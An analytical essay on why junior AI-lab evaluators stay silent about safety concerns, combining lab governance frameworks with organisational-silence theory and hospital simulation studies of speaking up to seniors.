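# Why junior AI researchers stay silent about safety concerns that challenge senior leaders

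## What it means to stay silent about safety in an AI lab

Employee silence is the deliberate withholding of a concern from people who could act on it. Organisational psychologists have studied it for more than two decades, and hospitals are among the workplaces they know best. At frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general AI models, the staff who test models for dangerous abilities often rank far below the executives who decide whether to release them. A junior tester may see a flaw in a release decision and say nothing. There is little evidence from inside the labs, and most of it comes from people who did speak up, so the better evidence on why juniors stay silent comes from medicine.

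### An invented case

In an invented case, a second-year evaluator at a frontier lab works on a team that tests new models for dangerous capabilities. The team is testing whether a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. The plan allows three weeks. It includes a run on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, since refusals hide what the model knows, and a follow-up in which biologists work with the model by hand. Then the chief executive announces a launch date on stage, which leaves six days for the test. The team runs only the automated questions, on a model that still refuses some of them. The score falls just below the threshold for stronger safeguards. The evaluator thinks a full test might well have put it over the threshold, but she isn't certain.

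Her doubt is reasonable by the industry's own standards. A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what safeguards they trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, and it treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document for regulators published a year later, repeats the point about lower bounds. A low score from a short test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

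### Where the concern can go

Suppose her lab works under rules like OpenAI's, which require a Capabilities Report containing the test results and "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation" of them. She would first go to the team lead, who has a say in how the results are written up. One sentence in the report about the missing runs would be enough. The lead can write that sentence, soften it or leave it out, and can ask for more days, but cannot move the launch.

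The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the danger threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", a slower study that may bring in human experts, which the six-day test lacked. Employees may request a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, except for very sensitive material, so the evaluator could at least find out what the group concluded.

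But the group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, because the group, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. So in the invented case, the person who announced the date also appoints the advisers and can reject their advice.

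Leadership's power to override the group has some merit, because somebody has to answer for the decision, and a panel with a veto could stall a launch without having to defend the delay. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, nonetheless includes a recommendation that OpenAI remove that power. OpenAI at least makes clear who decides. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found it generally unclear who holds the final decision or a veto. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. An evaluator at such a lab may struggle to find out whom she has to convince.

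The override rule is in the framework's second version, from April 2025, and may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept using the framework in the meantime. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed a model as Critical, the framework's top level, for the first time, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) used the same levels in November. Safety leadership has been changing too. In July, Chen reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety (*OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month, which the company disputes (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).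 A reorganisation can remove the one senior person a junior researcher would have gone to with a concern.

An executive who hears a safety concern may well act on it, but can't consider one that nobody has raised. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A month earlier, Axios reported, the company had put its largest planned training run of one type on hold. The invented chief executive might likewise reconsider the announcement if somebody raised the concern.

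The board oversees the chief executive and can reverse a decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from leadership and, according to OpenAI (2025), delay a release until the company resolves the safety concerns. These powers are the strongest internal check on a chief executive, but directors depend heavily on what leadership tells them.

The evaluator can try to reach them through a reporting line. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the most comprehensive at any frontier lab according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), she could go to the compliance team, anonymously if she liked. Compliance staff ask whether the right people are deciding with sufficient information, but they don't rule on the launch itself. Her complaint is that the information is insufficient, and they may pass it to senior leadership, the advisory group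 or the board's committee. They may equally find that the right people took part and take no further action.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that cover discussions with employees. Researchers could also tell these assessors about a shortened test without having to file a report.

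In California, she could also report to the state attorney general. State law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a lab violates its own framework, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, what counts as a violation remains unclear, and a hurried test may not break any rule. Governments can use stronger tools. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 model suspended in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security.

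The last audience for a concern is the public, which decides nothing directly but can embarrass a company into a delay. The law protects people who go to the press only in narrow circumstances. In the European Union, protection can apply when, for example, an earlier report to the company or an authority has led to no action within the legal time limit.

### What counts as silence

Voice, or speaking up, means telling someone with the power to act about a problem, concern or idea at work. Silence means deliberately keeping such a concern from people who could act on it. The two can occur in one conversation. Lainidi, Jendeby and colleagues (2023), in *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare*, give the example of someone who is troubled by a colleague's unprofessional behaviour and comments neutrally on workplace behaviour in general. The evaluator might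 tell her lead that the test was "a bit tight on time" without saying that she doesn't trust the score, and the minutes would still show that she had raised the issue.

An authority gradient is the difference in status and power between a junior and the senior whose decision is in question. The gradient is shallow between the evaluator and her lead but steep between her and the chief executive. Her lead also faces a steep gradient, as may everyone else who passes the concern upwards. Someone two levels above her can therefore drop the concern while she believes that she has passed it on.

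A junior researcher's reasons for keeping quiet fall roughly into fear and futility. She fears retaliation, which is any penalty for raising a concern, from exclusion and poor reviews to dismissal or loss of equity. The milder forms are hard to prove. OpenAI counts deliberate isolation as retaliation but not "honest feedback or performance management", and a bad review a few months after a complaint could be either. A team has psychological safety when its members share the belief that they won't be punished for raising problems or admitting errors. Futility is the belief that speaking up would change nothing. Even a team with plenty of psychological safety can stay silent about a launch date that the chief executive has already announced publicly, if its members think objecting won't change it.

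Whistleblowing is narrower than voice. It means reporting wrongdoing or danger through a protected route, inside the organisation or to an outside body. A researcher who raises a concern about a test with the lead over lunch is using voice, and reporting the same concern to the compliance team may also count as whistleblowing.

If a board member reads the file a year after a launch and finds no objections on record, several quite different sequences of events could explain why.

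The evaluator may not have noticed that the test had been shortened. If nobody had shown her the original three-week plan, the six-day test would have looked complete. In that case she wasn't staying silent, because she had no concern to raise, and she needed to see the plan rather than have a friendlier team.

Perhaps she noticed and was unsure. A short test is inconclusive, and a second-year employee has good reason to think that her lead knows something she doesn't, perhaps about an earlier run that covers the gap. While she is checking, she isn't withholding anything. But advisers who have to decide how far to trust a score would want to know about her doubt. If she then keeps it back because it is "only" a doubt, she has become silent, and she may not be able to tell when that happened.

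She may also have been sure enough and withheld the concern anyway, out of fear or futility. That is silence in the full sense.

An evaluator may also raise a concern and be ignored, as when her lead nods and later deletes the sentence about it. Inquiries into failures of medical care have found many cases like this, and Lainidi and colleagues report that organisations frequently fail to act on staff concerns until there is a disaster. Calling this silence would wrongly blame the evaluator. It can lead to silence later, though, because someone who has seen one warning ignored has reason to expect the same for the next. A course in speaking up might help an evaluator who is unsure or afraid, but it would do nothing for one who never saw the plan and very little for one whose lead deleted her warning.

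### Who counts as junior

"Junior" here means low in rank, new to the company and easy for managers to replace, largely regardless of age. Often a junior would also lose something important if she lost her job, such as a work visa that depends on it or unvested equity, meaning shares that become hers only if she stays long enough. Not every junior has all of these problems, and a citizen with savings risks less by speaking up than a colleague on a visa. Salary is a poor guide to how much a junior could lose, because a well-paid evaluator may still have most of her wealth, on paper, in shares she would forfeit by leaving.

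Dismissal harms highly paid star researchers less than junior ones, because rival labs compete to hire them, and it may harm the lab more. Stars can often get a meeting with the chief executive. If they resign in protest, newspapers report it, and that possibility gives them some leverage while they stay. They sometimes keep quiet too, out of loyalty or because they have a lot of unvested equity. But because stars have these advantages, a famous scientist's public break with a lab is poor evidence of what a second-year evaluator could do, or of what would happen to her if she tried.

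### Why the comparison is with hospitals

A trainee doctor who sees a consultant about to make a mistake is in much the same position as the evaluator. The consultant usually knows more and has influence over the trainee's career. The danger falls on someone outside the conversation, which is a patient in the hospital and the public in the case of the lab. OpenAI uses the term "severe harm" only for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

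The other reason is that researchers can stage the hospital version, and they have done so for decades. In a typical simulation, an actor playing the senior makes a deliberate error, and the researchers watch whether the trainee objects. They can then change the senior's manner and run it again. Doing the same with a real model launch would be very hard. But labs differ from hospitals in ways that limit the comparison, such as how long a mistake takes to show.

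Most of the hospital literature is weaker evidence than those experiments. Lainidi and colleagues reviewed 76 quantitative studies from 2016 to 2022, with about 122,000 participants, most of them nurses. The studies relied heavily on self-report questionnaires given at a single point in time. The review describes silence as the norm in healthcare and attempts to change it as disappointing. It also finds that researchers measure voice and silence in many different ways and share no common theory. Questionnaires record only the silence that people remember and are willing to admit, and people who never noticed a problem can't report having kept quiet about it. In a simulation, the researchers know that the error was there to see. The simulations therefore deserve more weight than the surveys on whether a senior's rank keeps juniors quiet.

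## Theories of why people withhold concerns from superiors

Most of the best-known theories of silence come from management research in ordinary companies, and they differ on what causes it. Silence may start with an employee's estimate of the benefits and risks of speaking up, with the way managers treat bad news, with habits people bring to the job, or with mistaken beliefs about what colleagues think. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about the others.

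### Fear and futility in one formula

The simplest theory treats speaking up as a gamble. A person speaks if

pB > rC

Here p is the chance that speaking up changes the decision, B is the value the speaker places on changing it, r is the chance of retaliation, and C is the harm retaliation would do to the speaker. Speaking up is futile when p is very small. Fear comes from the expected harm of retaliation, rC, on the right-hand side.

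Suppose B is 10 and C is 20 for everyone. These numbers, like the others in the table, only illustrate how the two causes interact.

| Who is deciding | p | r | pB | rC | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star researcher | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Junior evaluator | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4 | −3.7 |
| Junior with an anonymous channel | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Junior with a star's influence | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

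The anonymous channel cuts the junior's risk by 90% and removes most of her expected loss, but she still expects to lose slightly by speaking. She would expect to gain only if her risk fell below 1.5%. Even at zero risk she would gain only 0.3, which the effort of writing a report might cancel, so speaking up can still seem futile to her when she has nothing to fear. Greater influence alone isn't enough either. In the last row, leaders take her as seriously as they take the star, but the risk of retaliation still keeps her quiet. The table may also overstate the benefit of anonymous channels, because it leaves p unchanged when managers may well give an unsigned complaint less weight.

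Researchers distinguish two kinds of silence. *I feel I have no voice*, a study of hospital doctors in Ireland, uses "acquiescent" for the passive kind, in which people would like to speak but expect no change and disengage. In "quiescent" or "defensive" silence, people consciously weigh the risks and decide to keep quiet. The two look the same to managers, who may be wrong to assume that the problem is fear. In a 2009 American survey, more respondents blamed futility (26%) than fear (20%), according to Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don’t Speak Up at Work?* (2015).

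p depends on the listener. Burris et al. (2022) argue that people speak up largely to get a problem fixed, so the payoff depends on whether the listener can fix it. If the invented evaluator asks her lead only that the report include a sentence about the missing runs, the benefit is smaller, say 2, but p might be 0.5 and r only 0.02. Her expected gain is then 1 minus 0.4, or 0.6. So a junior researcher who would never challenge a launch date may still ask for a caveat.

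The result also depends heavily on whose benefit B measures. At the junior's original odds, speaking up is worthwhile only if B exceeds about 133. If she counted thousands of possible deaths in full, B would be far higher, and she ought to speak up almost regardless of the consequences for herself. A junior who keeps quiet about a possible catastrophe must think it very unlikely, give harm to strangers much less weight than her own career, or not be doing this calculation.

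Researchers could test the model's claim about futility at a lab that gave a large group of juniors real influence over release decisions without changing their protection against retaliation. If none of them became more willing to raise concerns, the claim would be wrong.

### Where the estimates come from

The formula takes p and r as given. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, tried to explain why so many people in the same company make the same pessimistic estimates. They used "organisational silence" to mean the widespread withholding of information about problems, which they treated as a property of the whole organisation.

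*Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the theory, traces employees' silence to senior managers' fear of negative feedback and to their unstated beliefs. Managers find negative feedback less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many also believe that employees look after themselves first, that senior managers know best and that disagreement is a sign of an unhealthy organization. Managers who hold these beliefs keep decisions to themselves and seldom ask for feedback. When they do ask, they go to people who already agree with them. If somebody objects to a change, they attribute the objection to self-interest or misunderstanding.

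Employees then see few ways to raise concerns with superiors, and they watch how managers respond to the occasional objection. Talking among themselves, they conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. This conclusion can be badly wrong. In Morrison and Milliken's example, someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses a promotion. Colleagues connect the two events, correctly or not, and as the story spreads, people treat one doubtful case as a general rule. In the model's terms, the whole staff overestimates r and underestimates p. Employees who are shut out also become less committed, which seems to confirm what the managers believed about them.

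If Morrison and Milliken's theory is right, staff silence should depend on how senior managers behave and should decrease when managers who behave differently take over. If staff stayed as quiet as ever after new leaders had welcomed bad news for several years, that would count against the theory. But Morrison and Milliken also expect distrust to outlast its causes and don't say by how long, so a defender could always argue that not enough time had passed. In their original article, they argued for the theory but did not test it.

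Raising a concern can be futile even when managers aren't hostile. In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) compared governance at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that competition can leave ethics oversight formally in place but without the authority to change decisions. If so, a junior researcher who expects nothing to come of an objection may be right. But Frimpong relied on company documents and published reports, so the study can't establish what junior staff believed or whether those beliefs kept them quiet.

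Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, looked for the cause in the employee's team. In her account, people hesitate to admit errors or ask for help because they might look incompetent to those who influence their pay and promotion. When they trust that teammates won't embarrass or punish them, they worry less about this and give more weight to the benefits of speaking up. She distinguished this psychological safety from closeness, since members of a close-knit group may be less willing to disagree.

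If the theory of psychological safety is right, teams in the same company should differ in how safe their members feel, and members of safer teams should hide problems less often. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, tested both predictions in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Safety varied between teams, and safer teams showed more learning behaviour, which includes talking about errors and seeking feedback. Safety accounted for 63% of the variation in learning behaviour when team members rated themselves and 35% when outside observers rated them. The lower figure is more trustworthy, because members who feel good about their team will rate it highly on both safety and learning behaviour.

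Edmondson also measured team efficacy, the belief that the team can turn new information into useful results. Efficacy is roughly similar to p, but it concerns the team's ability rather than a boss's willingness to listen. Once she controlled for safety, the effect of efficacy disappeared in the self-ratings but remained in the observers' ratings, where safety and efficacy together explained 40% of the variation. The article's abstract reports only the negative finding, but given the fuller results, futility could still be a separate cause.

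This evidence doesn't prove that psychological safety makes people speak up, because teams that already handle problems well may come to feel safe as a result. Managers can at least change how safe people feel. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a randomised trial at a global healthcare company in which managers were asked to hold regular one-to-one meetings. Psychological safety rose when the meetings dealt with employees' psychological needs.

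Knoll, Neves and colleagues later measured silence from fear and silence from resignation separately. In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, they asked 696 employees in 129 teams why they had kept quiet over the previous six weeks. Teams with more open managers reported less silence of both kinds, and the link was stronger for resignation (a coefficient of −0.75) than for fear (−0.49). A friendly climate in the organisation as a whole was linked to less silence from resignation but had no clear link to silence from fear. Managers who listen seem to reduce resignation more than fear, although the researchers hadn't predicted this difference.

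### Rules people bring with them

Every theory so far explains silence as a response to the employee's current workplace. James Detert, also a management researcher, and Edmondson proposed a cause that can operate even where the workplace is fine. An implicit voice theory is a taken-for-granted belief about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), they identified five such beliefs over four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation. The best known is that one should never embarrass the boss in public. The others are that employees shouldn't go over the boss's head, that a boss will take criticism of an existing practice personally, that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution, and that speaking up damages careers. Employees withheld even suggestions that would have helped the company.

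Two of these rules fit the hypothetical evaluator. The chief executive announced the launch date on stage, so any objection to it could embarrass the chief executive publicly. And an evaluator who waits for solid data before objecting to a shortened test will never get it, because the skipped runs would have produced that data.

According to Knoll and colleagues, people learn rules about speaking up from parents, teachers and coaches and later apply them to bosses. Each rule links a type of person to a response, such as holding back with someone in authority. People can usually state the rule when asked, but they don't notice when it is guiding them, so they never check whether it suits the boss they actually have. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson, who write that such silence sometimes comes with no intense fear, only "a sense of inappropriateness".

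The theory is needed only if people's rules help predict silence even after accounting for how open their boss is. Detert and Edmondson found that they do, and Knoll and colleagues found the same for rules that teammates share. In the latter survey, the manager's openness, the organisation's climate and some background variables together explained only about 4% of the variation in people's rules, which is consistent with people learning most of them elsewhere. But about 23% of the variation lay between teams, which childhood alone can't easily explain unless people with similar upbringings end up on the same teams. Colleagues apparently teach each other some of the rules.

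People may struggle to report, on a questionnaire, beliefs whose influence they don't notice. Fear may also lead an employee to agree both with the rules about speaking up and with statements about staying silent, which would create a correlation between the two. Two doctoral dissertations partly address these problems. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, asked supervisors how much their staff spoke up and found that staff belief in the rule against embarrassing the boss in public predicted the answers. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, made participants angry or fearful and found that their belief in the rules stayed generally stable, which suggests that the questionnaires measured more than a passing mood.

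### Misreading the room

Silence can also spread among people who are neither afraid nor bound by a rule. Suppose seven people attend the meeting at which the lead presents the six-day test, and five of them privately think it was too short. Each of the five sees calm faces, concludes that the others are satisfied and stays quiet, which misleads the other four in the same way. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone mistakes the others' silence for agreement. It lowers p, since a lone objector seems unlikely to win, and makes each doubter less sure of being right.

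Morrison and Milliken illustrate organisational silence with a version of "The Emperor's New Clothes" in which only the chief executive is fooled. The employees all know the truth and whisper about it behind closed doors, so each knows what the others think. Under pluralistic ignorance they would not whisper, because each would believe that the others saw clothes. If evaluators complain to each other over lunch but go quiet in the meeting, the cause is probably fear or a sense that speaking up is futile, rather than pluralistic ignorance.

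An anonymous poll would show more firmly whether pluralistic ignorance, in which people misread each other's views, kept the group quiet. The lead could ask everyone at the meeting to write down whether the test was long enough, and read out the result. If most had doubts and began to voice them after hearing the result, though nobody had gained any protection, they had been misreading each other. If they had doubts but still kept quiet, something else was holding them back. If the poll showed that people really did think the test was long enough, they had not been withholding concerns.

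Information can also stay hidden because groups mostly discuss what all their members already know and tend to leave out what only one member knows, according to earlier research that Edmondson cites. If the evaluator is the only person in the room who knows that the team skipped a run, the group may never discuss it.

### Leaving instead of speaking

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman noted that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, instead of complaining, which he called voice. Loyalty delays exit and so gives people a reason to try voice first. When leaving is easy, an organisation loses the members who care most about quality and might have been its best critics, but a believable threat to leave also makes managers listen to those who stay.

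Both effects help explain the gap between the star and the junior. The star's p was set at 0.3 partly because the lab would hate to lose a star. A junior whose visa depends on the job can't threaten to leave, and if she also expects nothing to come of speaking up, she stays silent.

Hirschman's theory predicts that more people will leave where they feel unable to speak up and other jobs are easy to find. In one of the least psychologically safe teams that Edmondson visited, a member complained that people were leaving "but none of the problems get addressed". A 2026 study, *Perceived organizational silence climate and turnover intention*, links a climate of silence to the intention to leave, by way of helplessness, withdrawal and burnout. This is only mild support, because intending to leave is much easier than leaving. Some public resignations from AI labs seem to fit the theory, but a resignation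 letter seldom shows whether its writer tried to raise concerns first.

### Calculation or habit

The cost-benefit model and the theory of implicit rules can't both be complete explanations of silence. In the cost-benefit model, people deliberately weigh the odds. Knoll and colleagues argue that research on silence has relied too heavily on this kind of deliberation, because much human behaviour is automatic.

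The theory that people weigh the risks and benefits of speaking up explains differences between people and situations rather well. It accounts for why a star researcher speaks more freely than a junior one, why the same junior researcher will ask her lead for a caveat but won't write to the board, and why protection should help some people more than others. It also fits Detert's findings on courage at work. *The Courage to Be Candid*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that the more courageous people think an act is, the less often it tends to happen, a pattern that holds consistently.

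The theory that people weigh the odds before speaking up does less well at explaining silence that protects no one. Employees hold back suggestions that their boss would welcome, and Knoll and colleagues note that some call speaking up pointless or frightening even though they have channels for it. The theory that people follow learned rules explains this easily, because someone applying a rule from school doesn't estimate the current odds. It is weaker at explaining why the same person speaks up one day but not another.

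Both theories have trouble explaining people who speak up even though they can expect to lose their jobs, sometimes with little hope of changing the decision. A defender of the model can add a term S for the guilt the speaker would feel if she stayed silent, so that she speaks if pB + S > rC. In the worked example, the junior would speak once S exceeded 3.7. This is plausible, but if the only evidence for a large S is that somebody spoke, no observation could disprove the model. Researchers would have to measure S beforehand, perhaps by asking people how they would feel about having kept quiet. Defenders of the rule theory can reply that such people learned a different rule, such as a professional duty to report danger, but they would also need independent evidence of that rule.

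Knoll and colleagues offer the most convincing way to combine the two theories. They suggest that a rule may begin as a conscious judgement. A team discusses whether to challenge its manager, finds that keeping quiet avoids trouble, and stops discussing it. New members then pick up the habit without hearing the reasons. On this view, people adopt the rule through calculation and keep it out of habit, even after the original reasons have gone. They surveyed people only once, so they couldn't show this happening. A lab could look for it by observing how staff respond when speaking up becomes less risky and the change is well publicised. Staff who weigh the risk each time should respond within weeks, while those following a rule should respond slowly, and only after seeing several colleagues speak up without coming to harm. The slower response seems more likely after a new hotline opens, so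 a low number of early reports would be poor evidence that it had failed.

### Good reasons to keep quiet

Some silence is reasonable. Questionnaires that Lainidi and colleagues reviewed include "lack of experience" among the motives for silence, as well as prosocial silence, which covers keeping a confidence for the sake of cooperation. *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* treats prosocial silence as a considerate choice, distinct from silence caused by fear or resignation. For example, an evaluator acts well by leaving the details of a dangerous biological method out of a large meeting and taking them to the one person who needs them.

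Deference is harder to assess because a senior scientist who has run fifty such tests probably does know more than a second-year employee. A junior who objected every time she was puzzled would also waste a lot of people's time. The model can allow for this by multiplying B by the chance that she is right. If she gives herself even odds, the 0.3 that she stood to gain falls to 0.15. But the senior scientist's greater experience is a reason to defer only if it bears on the point in doubt. If she knows that the team skipped a run and the lead doesn't, his experience doesn't put him in a better position to judge the matter.

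Doubting one's own judgement is also more reasonable in some jobs than in others. A trainee doctor who sees a tenfold overdose can point to the correct dose in a reference book. AI evaluators have no agreed standard for how many days a test for dangerous capabilities should take, or how hard they should try to draw out a model's capabilities. A junior evaluator who thinks six days is too few has only her own judgement to set against her lead's. Following the rule about solid data then looks more like ordinary scientific modesty than a habit left over from childhood.

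A lab could help distinguish reasonable doubt from fear or futility by publishing a minimum standard for its tests. If juniors then began to report every test that fell short, uncertainty had been holding them back, but if they stayed silent about tests that plainly fell short, the reason was something else. In the meantime, a junior with an honest doubt can raise it as a question. Asking whether an earlier run covers a gap commits her to very little and alerts the lead to a gap he may have missed.

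## Simulation experiments on rank and a senior's manner

Researchers have used hospital simulations to test whether a senior's behaviour keeps juniors quiet. They randomly assign each trainee to a scene with either a strict senior or a friendly one. The actor playing the senior makes the same dangerous error in both versions, and raters score the trainee's response, often from a video.

Trainees are assigned to groups at random, so a difference too large to be chance must come from what the researchers varied. Scoring is harder to get right because raters should not know which version they are watching, but they can often hear the senior's tone on the recording. Whether a trainee obeyed the order is a more reliable measure than how well the trainee argued, because it takes little judgement to score.

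### An encouraging or a discouraging surgeon

In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar, Minkoff and colleagues taught 55 medical students on a keyhole-surgery simulator to burn tissue, which seals the blood vessels, before cutting it. Each student then helped a senior surgeon remove a fallopian tube in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged 28 of the students with scripted lines such as "Your opinion is important." The other 27 heard lines such as "Do what I say. Save questions for next time." The operation was otherwise the same for everyone, and during it the surgeon told each student to cut without burning. Students counted as speaking up only if they questioned the instruction and did not cut.

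In the encouraged group 23 of 28 students spoke up (82%), against 8 of 27 in the discouraged group (30%). The difference is about 52 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 28 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 27) ≈ 0.114

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 30 to 75 points. Even at the bottom of that range, the surgeon would gain one extra objection for every three or so students encouraged.

The experiment had no neutral surgeon, so it can't show whether encouragement made students more likely to speak up or discouragement made them less likely to. Barzallo Salazar and colleagues conclude that a discouraging environment reduces speaking up, but their results would look the same if most students stay quiet by default and speak up when invited. If discouragement causes the silence, senior staff in a lab need only avoid being unpleasant, but if silence is the default, they have to ask for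 objections.

### Two experiments that found no clear effect

Sydor, Bould and Naik (2013), in *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis*, studied responses to a more serious order. They placed 49 anaesthesia trainees from two Canadian universities in a simulated operation on a severely bleeding patient. The patient was a Jehovah's Witness who had explicitly refused blood, but the senior anaesthetist, played by an actor, told the trainee to transfuse. The trainees believed the actor was a new member of staff they would soon be working with. The researchers varied the mood of the whole operating team. According to Wong (2015), in *Using qualitative and mixed methodologies to explore hierarchy in the operating room*, the team members treated each other in either a formal, impersonal way or an informal, friendly one.

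Raters scored the trainees on the modified Advocacy-Inquiry Scale, which runs up to 6. A score of about 3 means the trainee raised one question or objection and didn't follow it up. Scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Most trainees in both groups gave the blood, so a friendly team was not enough to stop them from obeying.

The trainees' own seniority did make a difference. Those in their final year challenged the order effectively, while second-years typically asked only one question or made only one objection. The difference seems to reflect rank, but trainees can't be randomly assigned to their final year. Final-years also know more medicine and may simply have been more confident in their judgment.

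Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) also varied the senior's own manner in *Power and conflict*. A consultant anaesthetist was strict and aloof with some trainees and open with others, and made clearly wrong decisions while a patient's airway was failing. The 34 trainees had four opportunities to object. The median best score was 3.0 with the strict consultant and 3.5 with the open one (p = 0.06). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, just over the conventional 5% threshold.

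The other scores in *Power and conflict* also tended to be higher with the open consultant. The middle half of trainees scored between 2.2 and 4.0 with the strict consultant and between 3.0 and 4.5 with the open one. The lowest of the trainees' best scores was 1.0 in the strict group and 2.5 in the open group. An open manner may have helped, but it wasn't enough, since the typical trainee in either group still challenged weakly. Some trainees may not have known how to object. In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) got better challenges from trainees they had taught how to challenge.

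### What groups of 25 can detect

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If about half of the participants would speak up anyway, the smallest difference that two groups of n people can detect with 80% power is about

2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% significance limit, and 0.84, from the 80% target. With 25 people in each group, the answer is 0.40, or 40 percentage points.

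| People per group | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 17 | 48 points |
| 25 | 40 points |
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 400 | 10 points |

If a friendly team led an extra 20 trainees in every 100 to refuse the order, the improvement would matter to any hospital, but an experiment the size of Sydor's would miss it about 70% of the time. With groups of that size, the difference between the two teams in the share of trainees who gave the blood has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way. The airway experiment used scores, which carry more information than a yes or no, but it was even smaller. If its 34 trainees were split evenly, the smallest difference it could reliably detect was slightly more than one point on the scale.

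If journals prefer significant results, the effects they publish from small experiments will also tend to be too large. With 25 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 28 points to be significant. The true effect of the surgeon's script may therefore be well below 52 points, although luck is very unlikely to explain all of it.

The experiments then conflict less, because an effect of 30 points would fall just inside the interval from the surgery experiment, and an experiment like Sydor's would still fail to detect it about four times in ten.

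### Other reasons the results might differ

The discouraging surgeon explicitly told students to save their questions, and the encouraging one told them that their opinions counted. The anaesthesia trainees' team was chatty but gave them no such message. People can like a boss without knowing whether the boss wants to be contradicted. If explicit permission is what matters, being approachable is a poor substitute for asking "what have I got wrong?" This is probably the most useful idea from the comparison, but it remains a guess until someone tests both approaches on the same people.

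The participants also differed in experience, since anaesthesia trainees may have spent years in operating theatres, where medical students have spent little time. If Detert and Edmondson are right that people learn rules about when to speak, the trainees had more time to learn the local ones, and half an hour with a pleasant stranger might not have changed those rules. The students may have been more willing to take the surgeon's script at face value.

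The errors also differed in how clear they were. The students had learned the correct order of steps that same day and could see that the surgeon had skipped one. The transfusion was more debatable. Dolenska, in *Consent in Jehovah's Witnesses*, pointed out that under UK law an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment binds doctors only if the patient signed it before a witness and stated that it applied even at the risk of death. Without such a document, the senior's order could have been lawful. Nethercott, in a letter printed beside Dolenska's, recalled a real operation in which a Jehovah's Witness bled to death after childbirth. The staff respected her refusal but argued fiercely about it at the time and for some time afterwards.

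Bould, Sutherland and colleagues (2015) answered this in *In reply*, where they wrote that Canadian law is clear and that both universities teach trainees that transfusing a patient who has refused blood is battery. Every participant except one, who had misheard the details, said afterwards that they had known not to give the blood. That is fairly convincing, although they said it after learning the exercise's real purpose, when it would have been awkward to admit they hadn't known the rule. If they did know, most of them carried out an order they believed was wrong, and reasonable deference to a senior's greater knowledge doesn't explain that.

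The experiments also measured speaking up differently. A student who asked "shouldn't I burn first?" and then cut anyway was counted as silent, while an anaesthesia trainee who raised a similar query and then obeyed would have earned a middling score. A senior's manner could affect whether juniors give in without much changing how well they argue. The airway experiment scored each trainee on their best effort out of four chances, so a trainee whom the strict consultant intimidated at first could still score well by objecting later. This may have narrowed the gap.

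A better trial would give trainees the same order from an encouraging, a neutral or a discouraging senior, with about 100 trainees in each group. Recruiting that many anaesthetists would be hard, which may be why the existing experiments are so small.

### Rank itself, and the senior's gender

These experiments show less about rank than they seem to, because the friendly surgeon outranked the students just as much as the unfriendly one did. To isolate rank, researchers would need a version in which a fellow trainee gives the same bad order. If students obeyed the trainee nearly as often, much of what looks like deference to seniors would be a habit of going along with colleagues.

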